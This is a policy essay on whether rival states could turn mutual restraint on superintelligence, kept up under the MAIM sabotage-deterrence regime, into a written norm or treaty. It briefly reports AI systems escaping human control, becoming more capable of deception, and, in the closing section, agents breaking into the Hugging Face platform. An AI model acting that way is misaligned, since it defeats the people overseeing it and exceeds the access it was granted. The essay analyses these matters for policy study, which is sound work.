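# Could Rival States Agree Not to Race for Superintelligence? From Unspoken Restraint to a Written Norm

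## What would it mean to codify restraint on superintelligence?

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though some of the world's most powerful companies are trying to, and governments have a stake in who builds it first. Rival states, chiefly the United States and China, could avoid a race through mutual forbearance, in which each refrains from trying to win on condition that the others refrain too. Codifying that restraint means putting it into agreed words in a joint statement, a non-binding agreement or a treaty.

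Each side would give up making a bid, meaning a state's attempt, directly or through its companies, to gain a decisive advantage by building superintelligence first. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals, including nuclear powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sizes of lead. A state with the smaller lead might have an AI-built cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's power grid. It could use this to coerce other states, but the rival would still have its missiles. Only the larger lead, a "strategic monopoly", is decisive, because it would also take away the value of the missiles, for instance through sensors that find every nuclear submarine or a defence that stops every warhead.

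Hendrycks and colleagues describe how software could produce superintelligence through intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research fast enough that each generation speeds up the next. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human pace, and then ten thousand copies of it. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival that reached the same starting point six months later would, at the end of that year, trail by five years' worth of progress at the old pace. They also think that a state that tried this as fast as it could would very probably lose control of the result, so an attempt threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails.

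*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will not wait while a rival pursues superintelligence. It describes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals respond to any such bid with preventive sabotage, from covert hacking of a training run to missile strikes on datacentres. MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, and that it needs no lengthy treaty talks, only that states recognise their situation together. If that is right, the United States and China are already holding back, or soon will be, without having said so. The question is then what saying so would add.

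### Two official senses of "super intelligence"

The vocabulary became harder to follow in September 2026. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and a week later he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to do so in their letters, websites and reports, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that for now the new term means whatever US statute already calls artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, so it probably includes spam filters. The definition may change, because the order also requires the President's science adviser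 to propose a new statutory one by late November 2026, which Congress could adopt or ignore.

An American official text with "super intelligence" in its title therefore need not concern superintelligence. On the day of the order, the President and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The same ambiguity affects diplomatic statements. Trump wrote that Xi Jinping seemed to like the new name when they met in Washington that month, and Beijing answered that it "respects the US side's wording", according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Neither remark is evidence that the two men discussed machines that outthink people.

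Some members of Congress still use the word in the strict sense. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills that would ban artificial superintelligence while leaving most AI legal, Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The executive branch and these members now use the word differently, so a foreign ministry has to work out which meaning applies in each American document it reads.

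### How rivals settle on a limit without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how adversaries can arrive at a shared limit that nobody has proposed aloud. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he set puzzles for people who could not communicate, such as meeting a stranger in New York on a given day with no place or hour arranged. Most of his respondents picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. They could coordinate on Grand Central, though it was no better a meeting place than a dozen others, because it stood out and each person expected it to stand out to the other. Schelling called such answers focal points.

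Rivals have a harder time coordinating than strangers looking for each other, because each rival prefers a different outcome. Schelling argued that rivals can still coordinate without talking if both would rather settle somewhere than nowhere. In this tacit bargaining, one side makes an offer through its actions, and the other accepts by matching them. A general who halts at a river shows his enemy where he is willing to stop. The enemy may halt there too, even if he would have preferred a line twenty miles further on, because the river is obvious to both sides and he can't indicate the other line without talking.

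Limits that stand out in this way tend to be differences of kind rather than degree. One of Schelling's examples was poison gas, which the main powers in Europe did not use on the battlefield in the Second World War. Two enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, but not on "some gas", because each would have to guess how much the other would tolerate, where, and against whom.

Superintelligence has no obvious boundary, like a river, that rivals could settle on without talking. A ban on all AI would be a clear limit, but no major government would accept it. The limits that people propose are mostly matters of degree, such as a cap on training compute (the total computation used to train a model) or on how much AI research AI systems may do by themselves. Two governments seem unlikely to arrive at the same number without communicating. Tacit bargaining also depends on each side seeing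 what the other does, and a training run is harder to see than an army crossing a river. Both points suggest that unspoken restraint will achieve less here than it did with poison gas, and that spelling out the limits may make a real difference.

### When restraint becomes a norm

States can show restraint without following a norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) adopts the standard definition of a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given ...". A state that shelves a bid for superintelligence because it expects hackers in its datacentres is being prudent. It follows a norm only if it and others believe that states ought not to make such bids. Outsiders can't observe that belief directly, but they can look for governments that feel they must justify going against it. Finnemore and Sikkink cite American officials who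 kept explaining why they needed land mines in South Korea, which they would have had no need to do without a norm against mines. By this test MAIM, if it exists, so far rests on mutual fear. It would start to become a norm when a government felt obliged to justify a project that looked like a bid.

In the same account, successful norms go through three stages. In the first, emergence, people whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs argue for the norm and win over a first group of states. The norm reaches a tipping point once enough states have adopted it, which rarely happens before about a third have. In the second stage, the cascade, other states join, partly to conform and partly for the sake of their standing. In the third, internalisation, people stop debating the norm, as few now debate whether women should vote. Women's suffrage spent more than eighty years in the first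 stage, from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 until about 1930, by which time twenty states had adopted it. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Many norms never reach the tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a good theory of why tipping happens when it does.

The number of supporting states, however, would be a poor measure of progress toward a norm of restraint on superintelligence. Some states are critical, meaning that a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The United States refused to join the ban on land mines, but support still grew from about 60 states in May 1997 to 124 by that December, because a country that gives up mines makes its own fields safer whatever the United States does. If 150 states renounced bids for superintelligence that they could never have mounted, their endorsement might embarrass the two that could,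 and a few of them have some leverage because they make chips or chipmaking machines. But if the United States and China stayed out, what the norm was meant to prevent could still happen. Nearly all of the difficulty is therefore in the early part of the norm's life cycle, when someone has to persuade the critical states.

### The steps from silence to a treaty

Finnemore and Sikkink find that most norms must become part of specific rules or organisations before they reach a tipping point, although women's suffrage was an exception. Written rules clarify what the norm is and what violates it, which are often disputed. They also set out how states should coordinate their disapproval and any sanctions. A text can include more or less of this detail, depending on what the parties will accept.

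| Step | What states do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit restraint | Each holds back and watches whether the other does | No words at all; either side can drop it without explanation |
| Unilateral declaration | One state announces what it will not do, perhaps on condition that its rivals follow | A public line that others can match, and a promise that critics can hold against the government |
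| Joint statement | Rivals announce the same words together | Each knows that the other accepts the line, and knows that the other knows it |
| Non-binding agreement | Rivals settle definitions and procedures in some detail, without legal force | Things to report, people to call and dates to meet, with no ratification |
| Treaty | States bind themselves in law, usually after ratification | Duties that outlast a change of government, rules for withdrawal, and grounds to suspend after a serious breach |

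The three middle steps all produce a declared norm, that is, a standard of conduct that states have announced without binding themselves by treaty.

A joint declaration does more than two separate ones. If Washington renounced "uncontrolled superintelligence" and Beijing renounced "technological hegemony", each could keep its word while doing exactly what the other feared. Shared wording leaves less room for this. It also creates what deterrence theorists call common knowledge, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider essential to MAIM. If both sides know in advance that each is ready to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, neither is likely to mistake an attack on a training run for the start of a general war.

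States can skip steps or stop at one of them for decades. An agreement's legal force is separate from its precision, since a treaty can be vague and a non-binding agreement can contain exact figures and a schedule of inspections. For AI, the less formal steps have a practical advantage. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, and its definition of a forbidden project might be out of date by the time they did. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't intend the stand-off to last for decades, which somewhat favours a text that the parties can easily revise. The disadvantage is that the next president can abandon a non-binding text simply by announcing it.

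Even an agreement that requires little may slowly do some good. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that regular joint work on procedures can build habits of trust, and that norms sometimes change as a by-product. A channel for reporting AI incidents may therefore be worth having even if it forbids nothing, though this argument is weak if intelligence recursion could be complete in a year or two.

### Four things a text could contain

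Two people can both favour "codifying restraint" and have quite different clauses in mind. A text could contain any of the following:

- a ban on bids;
- a penalty for making one, up to and including sabotage;
- an assurance, meaning a credible promise that rivals will not attack or exploit a state which complies;
- a means of checking, or verification, meaning agreed procedures by which one side can establish whether the other is complying.

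When Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium toothless, they mean a ban with no supporting provisions. They argue that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. Such bans exist in other fields. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits an entire class of weapons but provides no inspectors.

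Governments could also write down the penalty for a bid for superintelligence without banning such bids. Hendrycks and colleagues want the AI powers to clarify their escalation ladder, which runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to strikes on datacentres and then wider hostilities. If two states each published such a ladder, each would know how the other might respond to a bid. That would be useful, but it would not create a norm, because neither state would have promised anything about its own projects or conceded that bids are wrong. A joint text on penalties would be stranger, since each government would be agreeing in writing that the other may, under certain conditions, break into its datacentres. An indirect agreement is easier to imagine. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences,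 which left each open to retaliation by the other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest similar understandings against fortifying large datacentres, which would preserve the threat of sabotage without mentioning it.

Assurances that compliant states will be safe get less attention than threats, but they may matter most to a state deciding whether to comply. A threat gives that state a reason to hold back only if doing so keeps it safe. If it expects rivals to wreck its datacentres regardless, or to use the pause to get ahead, it might as well try to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* addresses part of this problem by proposing that states distinguish destabilising projects from datacentres that merely run consumer AI services, so that nobody sabotages the latter. That would protect a compliant state from attack by mistake, but not from a rival that signs, waits and then races.

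States can also agree to checks without agreeing to limits. The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but it didn't limit any weapons. A state can spy on its rivals or sabotage their projects without their permission. But inspections need the rival's consent, and so do the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues mention, which several states together could use to disable a project. Their claim that MAIM can do without treaty negotiations therefore seems incomplete, because the stand-off may begin without an agreement, but half of the tools they list for keeping it stable require one.

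Anyone who tries to write such a text faces three obstacles. First, it is unclear when permitted AI development becomes a forbidden bid for superintelligence, and under MAIM a state can expect sabotage as soon as any rival thinks its project too risky. Second, the gains from a bid would go mostly to whoever moved first and could last for years or indefinitely, so a state that expects to win has the most to lose by holding back. Third, a bid is hard to detect, because a datacentre training a dangerous new system can look from the outside much like one answering customers' questions.

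## How is the threat of sabotage meant to hold rivals back?

MAIM is an attempt to explain how rivals that don't trust each other's promises might still hold back out of fear. An American bid for superintelligence would threaten China whether the Americans kept control of what they built or lost it, so China would rather sabotage the project than wait for the result. Washington can anticipate this, and if it expects the sabotage to succeed before the project pays off, it has little reason to begin. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese bid.

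Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered early critics and filled in parts of this argument. They doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure a rival such as Russia. The risk of losing control of it gives even allies a reason to object. They also think that states have the means to act. Training the most capable models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security against hostile intelligence services, and a powerful state could hold up the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands would not need much persuading, because spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it are already their job.

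Hendrycks and colleagues think the stand-off would need some maintenance to remain stable. Besides clarifying the escalation ladder, they want states to build large datacentres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack on one would kill few people. Better cyber capabilities would let a state try a cyberattack before using missiles. With inspections, states wouldn't have to rely on espionage alone when deciding whether to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes, which a threat might not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments should tie the threat to concrete national interests and keep talking about which projects would provoke an attack. Most of these measures are meant to keep states from attacking a harmless project or mistaking a limited attack for the start of a war.

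It is less clear how much of this already exists, partly because its proponents have described it differently in different places. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the position the AI powers are already in, while its executive summary says that they are approaching it. Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expected it to become the default regime as nations recognized the possibility. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the forecast that states will stop each other's bids by threat or attack from the recommendation that they should, because slow development under mutual threat is the safest path available.

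The claim looks premature as a description of the present. States probably can sabotage each other's AI projects, but a threat deters only a government that expects someone to carry it out. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, asks why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Perhaps nobody has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke them. That would make MAIM a prediction about a later stage, which is how the TIME essay presents it.

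### Prevention instead of retaliation

Mutual assured destruction deters by the threat of retaliation. Theorists call this deterrence by punishment, because the attacker may get what it wanted and still end up worse off. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, in which the deterring state makes the act likely to fail. MIRI notes that theorists often consider denial more stable and less escalatory, if it works. Retaliation can follow hours after a nuclear attack, but sabotage must come before the bid produces an AI capable of blocking it.

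Mazarr, an analyst at the research institute RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. On this account, the nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side stays ready to strike first, in peacetime, based on what it believes about a research project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ. They call the nuclear parallel a teaching aid and offer American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a closer analogy. They also set a lower standard for success, since MAIM would have to hold only for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify.

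The Iranian analogy is more accurate, but not very encouraging. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them. Iran also continued its programme through years of sabotage and threats, and in June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites. Repeated attacks may hold back a programme, but they are needed only when the threat of attack has failed to deter it.

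In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and argue that AI lacks or may lack each one. The table sets their doubts beside the answers from MAIM's proponents.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | The proponents' answer |
|---|---|---|
| An unmistakable trigger | AI improves in small steps, so no single step justifies an attack | Intelligence recursion is a usable line, and vague lines can deter too |
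| Visible warning | States could hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do | Recursion would probably take months or years, and inspections would help |
| A known attacker | AI could help an attacker to imitate someone else | MAIM works whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-enabled attack | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
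| A response that almost always succeeds | Developers could rebuild or move their projects | Protecting a project costs time and money, which slows the bid |
| Weapons that stay inert until someone uses them | Advanced AI might escape control | This gives rivals a further reason to intervene |
| Shared understanding of the situation | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Norms will adapt as officials grasp the stakes |

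The answer on attribution is only partly convincing. Repeated training failures will slow a rival's bid no matter who causes them, and an unidentified saboteur faces less risk of retaliation. But under MAIM, early, limited attacks are also meant to warn the rival that it has gone too far. If a failure is unexplained, the rival's engineers may put it down to a bug and miss the warning. So a government that uses covert sabotage as a warning has to let its victim know, privately or otherwise, who did it and why, which raises the risk of retaliation again.

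### How likely would sabotage have to be?

A simple model makes the requirements easier to see. It is illustrative, and the numbers are invented. Let V be the value of a successful bid to the state that makes it, and L the loss to that state if a rival sabotages the bid, both compared with not bidding at all. Let d be the chance that the rival detects the bid in time, and s the chance that its sabotage then works. The bid fails with probability ds, so its average value is (1 − ds)V − dsL. That is negative, and the threat deters the bid, when

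ds > V / (V + L).

With V = 10 and L = 2, ds must exceed 0.83, so the rival would need, for example, a 92% chance of detecting the bid and a 92% chance of wrecking it. With L = 10, ds must exceed only 0.5, or a little over 70% for each. Detection is already in dispute. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes reliable observation as harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

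The size of L is also disputed. In a 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts development itself or a rival destroys the programme. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced regardless, because it would slow that state down. But the objection is serious for the model. If a state loses as much by stopping voluntarily as by having a rival wreck its project, L is close to zero. With L = 0.5, ds must exceed 0.95 to make the bid worse than holding back, and with L = 0 even certain sabotage would not be enough.

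A better reply draws on their own proposal to threaten only especially dangerous methods, such as intelligence recursion. A state that avoided those methods would keep its ordinary AI industry, including its revenue and military uses, but would put at least some of that at risk if it tried them, since the same datacentres can serve both purposes. L is then the value of what the state would lose, which could be large. This works only if states that avoid the dangerous methods are not sabotaged.

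Two additions to the basic model make deterrence harder. First, leaders who detect a bid might lose their nerve and not attack, whereas in the basic model an attack is certain to follow detection. If detection, the decision to attack and the attack itself each have a 90% chance, the bid fails 73% of the time, which is enough to deter it when L is 10 but not when L is 2. Second, holding back may itself bring a loss, because the other side might cheat. Call the average loss F. The condition for deterrence becomes ds > (V + F) / (V + L). With V and L both at 10 and F at 5, the threshold for ds rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and once F is as large as L, no threat of sabotage can deter the bid. Even under the threat of sabotage, then, each side still needs assurance that the other won't cheat.

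Leaders do not decide by averages. MIRI suggests that cautious ones might give up a bid even if the odds of failure are much lower than the arithmetic requires, because they would hate to lose a huge investment or set off a crisis. It also points out that fear or ambition could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse. The model cannot show which is more likely.

### Would an attack stop a project or only delay it?

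The best-known case of preventive sabotage by software is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz by changing how they ran. MIRI cites it as a warning that such attacks may achieve little. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

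AI projects may recover at least as easily. Developers watch a model's performance closely throughout training, so they would probably notice interference, and they can return to a version saved before the damage. The hardware could also be hard to destroy, because it may be spread over several sites, differ between them and belong to different companies. MIRI expects that operators could often limit an attack on it by simple measures such as switching off the power. Missile strikes would also have to reach many sites, and Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

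Delaney gives more weight to the reasons sabotage might work. The chips needed for frontier training are now concentrated in relatively few places, which makes them easier to disable. A saboteur might also corrupt a model in ways its developers could not find, or merely claim to have done so, and a government that no longer trusted its own AI would hesitate to use it in weapons or strategy. The most severe option he considers, nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, might set a country's AI back by years, but it adds little to a theory about avoiding war because it would itself be a nuclear attack.

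Even a small chance of recovery can weaken the threat considerably. If a sabotaged project still has a chance r of eventually winning, the condition in the simple model, leaving F aside, becomes ds > V / ((1 − r)V + L). With V = 10, L = 2 and r = 0.2, the right-hand side is exactly 1, so even certain detection followed by certain sabotage would only make the bid break even. With L = 10, the requirement is about 0.56, not much more than the 0.5 required when r = 0. So if sabotage merely delays projects, the threat has to include a heavier loss, most obviously from attacks on the rival's wider economy or armed forces. MIRI sees this as a shift from denial to punishment, the kind of deterrence more likely to escalate.

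Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer that delay matters because the danger lies in the gap between rivals. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts theft of a model as a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap just as destroying the original would. Wildeford and Delaney estimated at the time that China was about six months behind the United States. An attack that set the leader back six months could erase that lead, provided it came before an intelligence recursion had multiplied the lead's effect.

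But rivals that delayed each other through sabotage would not be showing restraint. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both sides carried on more slowly. MIRI had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes halted development. It admits that the sample is small, and players don't face the real losses that states would. Some people would welcome the extra time, but the players had not agreed not to race and did not behave as if they had.

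In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks suggest that a state without nuclear weapons or a leading AI industry can hit major commercial datacentres, at least near its borders, and will target them in wartime. But they provide almost no evidence about deterrence, because they took place during an existing conflict and the buildings were in third countries. No state is known to have attacked a datacentre to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence. Such an attack on American or Chinese soil in peacetime would be a much larger step.

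### The argument over protecting datacentres

A state could lower s and escape the threat by making its projects hard to sabotage. Delaney describes doing this by moving training into hardened underground sites or spreading it over many places. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that both would divert a lot of money and effort from the research. A state that insisted on them, while refusing inspection and ignoring smaller attacks, would also reveal its intentions.

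The cost of protection may not be decisive, because a government that expected its bid for superintelligence to bring permanent security would spend a great deal to protect it. It would gain most by doing so early, before anybody was alarmed. Its rival would then have to consider attacking before the protection was complete. As with any preventive strategy, building the protection can therefore bring forward the attack it was meant to stop.

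Governments and companies also have ordinary reasons to protect AI systems, such as preventing theft and terrorism. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that a sabotage regime requires security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough to let rival states monitor and disrupt one another's progress. That range is narrow, and companies have no reason of their own to aim for it. For readers who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney's suggestions include forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity so that foreign states can see into American projects and disrupt them without missiles. American politicians would have some difficulty defending this policy in public.

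Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants the United States to disperse, hide and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to gain from attacking it. He also wants both countries to pledge formally not to attack each other's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Both proposals are meant to recreate what made the nuclear stand-off stable, which was that striking first achieved nothing.

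Whether to protect datacentres or leave them exposed depends mainly on how suddenly one expects superintelligence to arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with advances in some fields coming years before others, so that no single moment gives anyone complete dominance. In that case a rival's datacentres can safely be well protected, because the AI inside them won't overturn the balance of power in a few months. But if an intelligence recursion can turn a short lead into a huge one, protecting datacentres shields the project that everyone else needs to stop. Mazarr's optimism about timing is the weakest part of his case, since he offers only general reasons for gradual progress and a government would be staking its survival on them. The proponents of MAIM have a similar problem, because they would have states leave their datacentres exposed to guard against a leap that may never happen.

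### Would a state carry out the threat?

A government that could sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence might still choose not to. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders would have to weigh that risk before disabling an American AI project, and they might accept the possibility of American dominance later rather than risk nuclear war now. Sabotage would also go against current norms, because governments treat training an AI as legitimate business and firing missiles at datacentres as an act of war. A leader who wanted to reverse those judgements would have to do it quickly, with advisers who might not believe that superintelligence was close.

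Hendrycks and Khoja reply that strategic norms change with circumstances. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, but a few decades later it was the basis of American and Soviet policy. That is true, although the change came after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and both countries had built large arsenals. No comparable event has shown what a successful bid for superintelligence would mean. They argue more convincingly that a state can start with espionage and minor disruption rather than missiles and watch how the rival responds, which gives both governments time to negotiate. MIRI agrees that escalating step by step could help a state prove its resolve. However, Delaney notes that China has a history of issuing "final warnings" and not acting on them, so Washington might think its early steps were a bluff.

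Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that push states towards preventive attacks and asks how they would apply to AGI. RAND's version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that preventive attack is relatively more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one.

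This is a problem for MAIM as a source of mutual restraint. The theory needs lagging states to threaten the leader, because the leader is best placed to make a successful bid. If leaders are more willing to attack, the threat falls mostly on lagging states and protects the leader's position. American discussion already has some of this slant. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. The recommendation suggests that, as of August 2026, its authors thought Washington had not worked this out. The exercise also covers only how to stop another state's bid, not how a state might give up its own.

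According to a passage from the RAND study quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first state to keep its lead. These are more or less the beliefs that MAIM's proponents want governments to hold. Nobody would carry out the threat without them, but they might also lead a frightened government to carry it out too soon. The RAND commentary of 2025 warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's projects so intensely that misjudgement became likely.

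Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates such dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack, and that escalation ladders, talks and inspections would reduce the temptation. I find no reason in the published exchange to reject their claim about these stabilising measures, since a government that knows what will provoke an attack can avoid it.

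The threat of sabotage itself is harder to defend in the same way. Announcing it may make a reckless bid for superintelligence less likely, but it also leaves each government to choose between acting on uncertain information and losing credibility.

Delaney has put rough probabilities on each step of the sequence, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of the full sequence is therefore about 25%. He presents these figures as one researcher's judgements. They also imply a chance of about 17%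 that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome that most worries the critics.

He expects the United States to back down partly because a China alarmed enough to sabotage American projects would probably also be willing to limit its own development in return for American limits. The American government could then present a slowdown as a bargain, or as a response to its own safety worries, and avoid looking as if it had surrendered to a threat. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, Washington would probably escalate.

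### From a threat to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja think that deterrence could lead to such a bargain. Wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and governments won't hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason. The threat of sabotage would provide both the reason and, at first, the means of enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification. Barnett and Scher also hope that a sabotage regime could give way to an international agreement with verification, though they think such a regime carries a high risk of war and are unsure whether it would be stable.

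*Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to use the threat of an attack to obtain inspections, but MIRI sees a problem with this. A state can't credibly threaten to attack when its rival begins a bid for superintelligence if it can't see whether the bid has begun, and it wants inspections because it can't see this. It could instead threaten other targets, such as ordinary datacentres or sites unrelated to AI, until the rival allowed inspections. MIRI believes that this would be unprecedented, and that states would have good reason to resist it as blackmail. It prefers to direct the threat at earlier and more visible stages, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacentres, though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

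## What restraint have the United States and China shown so far?

Two governments can put an unspoken norm in writing only if they already follow it. They could also agree to a rule that neither yet follows, but that would create a new norm and require each to give something up on signing. So it matters whether the United States or China is now holding back from a bid for superintelligence.

A state that has made no bid for superintelligence is showing restraint only if it has decided against one. It may instead lack the means or see little point in trying.

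One way to tell whether a government is holding back or simply lacks the means to race is to watch what it does when an obstacle shrinks. A government that lacked the means will use new ones as they arrive, while one that was holding back will leave some unused and probably explain why. Mutual forbearance also requires each side's restraint to depend on the other's. Evidence of it would be a government that slowed down when its rival did, or that warned it would speed up again if the rival cheated.

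### China is short of chips

The evidence on China points mostly to inability rather than restraint. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that researchers at leading Chinese laboratories say they trail the American ones by months or more, and names the American ban on exporting the best AI chips as one big reason. Writing in a Party journal in June, 杨 conceded in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?", 2026) that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. He hoped the shortage would push Chinese engineers towards new methods, and did not suggest that China should want less computing power.

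Chinese companies also seem to take extra computing power when they can get it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' datacentres, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences. Washington probably imposed the rule because it thought Chinese firms were using those chips. This doesn't prove that Beijing wants superintelligence, since the same chips run chatbots and factory software, but it is evidence that China is not deliberately leaving computing power unused.

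Beijing may also see less point in a bid for superintelligence than MAIM's proponents assume. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Americans treat AI as a winner-takes-all contest, while Beijing expects to catch up even if the United States gets there first, as China did with electric cars and smartphones. The Russian technology site iXBT quotes him in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (2026), a report on China's rejection of a slowdown. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the similar impression that Chinese AI companies are starting to take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence.

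If they are right, fear of American sabotage does little to explain why China hasn't made a bid. China would also have less reason to sabotage an American bid, because it wouldn't expect to lose everything. This attitude may not last. jacquesthibs also reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

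### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. China dismissed the alarm as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, added that such talk only got in the way of sensible global governance. The state newspaper China Daily gave its view in the headline *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026).

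The day after Amodei's essay appeared, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article calling AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. The dangers he discussed, as described in NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, were mostly political: hostile forces spreading rumours with deepfakes, foreign spies mining Chinese data, and countries with a lead in AI citing national security to restrict technology. He did not mention the American calls to slow down.

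Chinese officials nevertheless know of the danger that AI might escape human control. In 2025 the country's internet regulator warned that AI might one day make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. Its 2026 update added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. The official response is to regulate AI while continuing to build it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), a commentary on who should take the blame if AI gets out of control, concluded that AI should be governed faster as it is developed, and that refusing to develop it was certainly not the answer.

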